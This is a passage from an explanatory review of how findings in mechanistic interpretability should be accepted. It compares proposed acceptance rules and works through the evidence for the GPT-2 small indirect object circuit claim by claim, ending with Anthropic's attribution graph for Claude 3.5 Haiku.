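Repeated analyses can all produce the same error, so agreement alone should not be enough to accept a finding. Mahale's filability criterion requires only agreement across specifications. Other published proposals add criteria based on what happens when researchers intervene on the network, how the methods could fail, or who has checked the work.

### Testing a circuit on inputs with the same meaning

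*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) uses "triangulation" in an unusual sense, to mean varying the inputs instead of the methods. For example, an analyst might give a translation model the same sentence in English, German and Spanish. A circuit that carries the meaning should work in all three languages.

Suppose the claim is that a circuit carries the gender of the person a sentence is about. The analyst scores how strongly the model favours one grammatical form in its French translation, then applies four kinds of intervention:

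| Intervention | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit | The score falls by at least τ_N |
| Patch the circuit from an input with a different meaning | The score moves in the predicted direction by at least τ_S |
| Patch the circuit from an input with the same meaning in another language | The score changes by at most ε |
| Patch only a circuit that detects the language | The score changes by at most ε |

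The first row tests necessity, the second tests sufficiency, and the last two test invariance. The triangulation score is the share of randomly drawn interventions that pass. Long accepts the circuit if this share reaches a minimum η, both overall and in each language. To choose η, the analyst runs the same test on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and picks a value that few of them reach.

Averaging across interventions can lead to accepting a bad circuit. If the four interventions are equally common, an irrelevant circuit will usually pass the last two and score about 0.5. A minimum of 0.6 might exclude most placebos, but a circuit that fails every sufficiency test and passes everything else would still score 0.75. Long describes sufficiency as a requirement, so the rule should set a separate minimum for each kind of intervention.

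The rule could also reject a correct finding. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally write the answer in the indirect object task, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The disabled heads would probably fail a necessity test, even though they write the answer in the intact network.

Long allows each language to have a different circuit, with learned maps connecting the circuits' activations. A flexible map could perform part of the computation itself, as the nonlinear maps did in Sutter and colleagues' random networks. Long limits how far a map may alter the activations and fits it on separate data, but does not require a test on a random network. The rule comes from a single-author workshop paper that proposes a protocol but reports no results, so its error rates are unknown.

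### Tiers of evidence

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for grading claims about circuits. Its home page names no author or institution. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five tiers, each of which adds requirements to the one before:

| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a prediction that could fail and a measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disabling the mechanism matters more than disabling random components |
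| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough for the behaviour, other behaviours mostly survive without it, and the result is repeatable |
| Triangulated | Methods with different weaknesses agree, and the finding holds on new prompts or in another model size |
| Validated | Researchers understand every component, have confirmed a new numerical prediction and have tested where the mechanism stops working |

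The weakest kind of evidence sets the tier, so a strong ablation result cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. For the Triangulated tier, analysts have to state each method's assumptions and report the robust core, meaning the components that every method finds. This requirement is close to Wimsatt's idea of robustness, much closer than Long's rule is. But it would fail on the network with two redundant paths, because two methods could each find a different path, leaving the core empty.

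The framework's own examples show how easily an analyst can mistake related methods for independent ones. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* treats two variants of patching as closer to replication than to triangulation. But it lists a core of the indirect object circuit as Triangulated because Wang and colleagues' manual analysis, ACDC and EAP-IG agree on it, even though all three rely mainly on patching or on gradient approximations of patching. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* grades the full circuit only "causally suggestive", which seems fairer given how the circuit was found.

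The tiers also differ between Mechanistic Validity's pages. *The Five Validity Types* places Triangulated below Mechanistically supported, and *Verdict Anatomy* defines Triangulated without mentioning a second method. An author could claim the Triangulated label on quite different evidence. The framework is more useful for identifying missing experiments than for reaching verdicts.

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes registering a prediction and testing it blind on models that were not used to discover the finding. This guards against fitting the explanation to the data. But a failed prediction may not mean the finding is wrong about the original models, since the new ones may work differently.

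### Continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms after a paper appears.

Lan and colleagues' main example is small networks that learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published conflicting explanations of the same mechanism, and both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues (2025) later reconciled the two accounts. According to Lan and colleagues, each was partly right, but the two could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. It would therefore have been wrong to accept either paper as the full explanation or to reject both because they disagreed.

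The proposed platform has no users yet. The proposal sets no threshold for accepting a claim, and Lan and colleagues warn against treating its guidelines as a checklist. A false claim could survive on the platform because nobody finds it interesting enough to check, or because everyone who checks it makes the same mistake. The most promising part is a system that records which assumptions each claim depends on. If an assumption fails, the system would mark down the claims that rest on it and alert people who follow them. This could reveal that five apparently separate findings all depend on one set of corrupt prompts. The system would also have to consider the other evidence for each claim, or it would mark down true claims too.

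### The indirect object circuit, claim by claim

Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. Their preprint describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, although the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues counts 28. On the prompt about John and Mary, their account runs as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
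2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the prompt and turn the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
4. If the name movers fail, backup name movers take over.

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network, and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) had large positive effects on the answer. They then multiplied the network's internal representation of a name by a head's weights and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. The name was there in over 95% of cases for each of the three heads, but in under 20% for an average head. A badly chosen corrupt prompt could distort the path patching results, but it could not produce this pattern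 in the weights.

The S-inhibition claim depends more on patching. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signals from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Further experiments separated information about which name to avoid from information about its position, and position mattered more. They also tested the attention of the duplicate-token and induction heads on random tokens, but didn't have time for some planned checks of these heads' weights.

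A behavioural test supports the algorithm. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The result is good evidence that the model detects duplicates, but any other set of heads that detected them could have produced it too.

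### Why some heads are hard to find

The backup heads came to light only after Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers together. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why ordinary patching misses them. Here are invented logit differences for one backup head:

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 3.5 |
| Clean prompt, head corrupted | 3.4 |
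| Corrupt prompt | 0 |
| Corrupt prompt, head restored | 1.0 |

Corrupting the head in the clean run (noising) gives an effect of 3.5 − 3.4 = 0.1. Restoring it in the corrupt run (denoising) gives 1.0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference the interaction:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

Here the value is −0.9, which is negative because the rest of the clean network can compensate when the head fails. An analyst who ranks heads by noising alone would miss this head.

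Denoising has the opposite weakness. It shows almost no effect for duplicate-token and previous-token heads, because their signals matter only if other heads are also working normally. The agreement between noising and denoising also depends on the corrupt prompt. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupt prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. Two searches can therefore miss different parts of the same circuit even when both are calculated correctly.

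The takeover is well supported, but the label "backup name mover" fits some heads better than others. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the knockout. Only four closely resembled name movers in the intact network, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

### What later work confirmed

Some later checks of the circuit add much more evidence than others. ACDC and EAP-IG reportedly recover a core of the same heads, but they usually use similar prompts and corrupt inputs. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes two search methods, IBCircuit and CD-T, that need only clean prompts. If these found the same heads, a fault in the corrupt inputs could not explain the match.

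Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt format and found that the model reused many of the heads and paths in Wang and colleagues' circuit. This makes it less likely that the heads fit only the original templates, but it does not test the patching method.

AI agents that rediscover the published circuit support the finding less than they seem to. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit and named some of its heads, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. An agent that already knows the answer can steer its experiments towards it, so its agreement with the paper is not independent evidence.

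Wang and colleagues' own tests had already shown that the list of heads was incomplete. A complete circuit should respond to knockouts as the full network does. Random knockouts gave similar results in both, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original difference of 3.56. The list also leaves out the first MLP, the only one the model needed when Wang and colleagues disabled the MLPs one at a time.

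The heads on the list are clearly important together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of all 26 with those from prompts with unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by about 4.7. Replacing all 144 heads in the network lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads evidently push towards the wrong name when the circuit's activations are replaced.

The evidence needed for a claim about circuit size depends on how the claim is worded. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one working example proves that some circuit of a given size is enough, but proving that no smaller circuit would work requires ruling out every smaller one. With 144 heads, there are nearly 10²⁸ sets of 25 or fewer.

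On this evidence, the separate claims deserve different verdicts:

| Claim about GPT-2 small | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects repeated names | Behaviour when the right name is repeated | Accept |
| Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names | Patching, attention and weights | Accept |
| Other heads take over from them | Joint knockout and interactions | Accept, but not the exact list of eight |
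| S-inhibition heads turn name movers away from the subject | Patching and attention | Accept provisionally |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads supply the subject's position | Patching, and attention on random tokens | Accept provisionally, pending checks of the weights |
| The 26 heads are the complete mechanism | Worst-case knockouts and the first MLP | Reject |
| One particular list of edges is correct | Lists change with the method, metric and data | Do not accept any single list |

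A Jaccard index for the whole circuit would hide these differences. The index for the edge lists in Mahale's sweep is far below the proposed threshold of 0.8, but that is no reason to doubt that head 9.9 copies names.

### An attribution graph of Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applies a similar combination of tracing and intervention to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". The paper examines whether the model works out "Texas" on the way.

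Researchers first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLPs' computation using a large dictionary of features. They used it to build an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph showed a route from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". As a second check, they replaced the Texas features with California features in Claude itself, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

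The intervention is partly independent of the graph. It runs in the real model, so it can expose a route that exists only in the transcoder's imitation, or errors caused by holding the model's attention patterns fixed in the graph. But both methods use the same dictionary, and the same researchers chose and labelled the features. If the Texas features also carried information specifically about Austin, the graph and the intervention could both look right even though the label was too simple.

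The result justifies accepting that Claude uses information along these directions to choose the capital. It is weaker evidence that the labels are exact, and it does not show that the graph contains every route to the answer. Long also concludes from the same study that one computation can mix shared and language-specific parts, so an acceptance rule should not require an identical circuit in every language.

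A more independent check of the Dallas finding would not use the dictionary. Researchers could ask the model the same question about Oakland, copy whole activations from the middle layers into the Dallas run, and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". This patch would be less precise than the feature swap because it moves more than the identity of the state, but a mislabelled feature could not explain its success.
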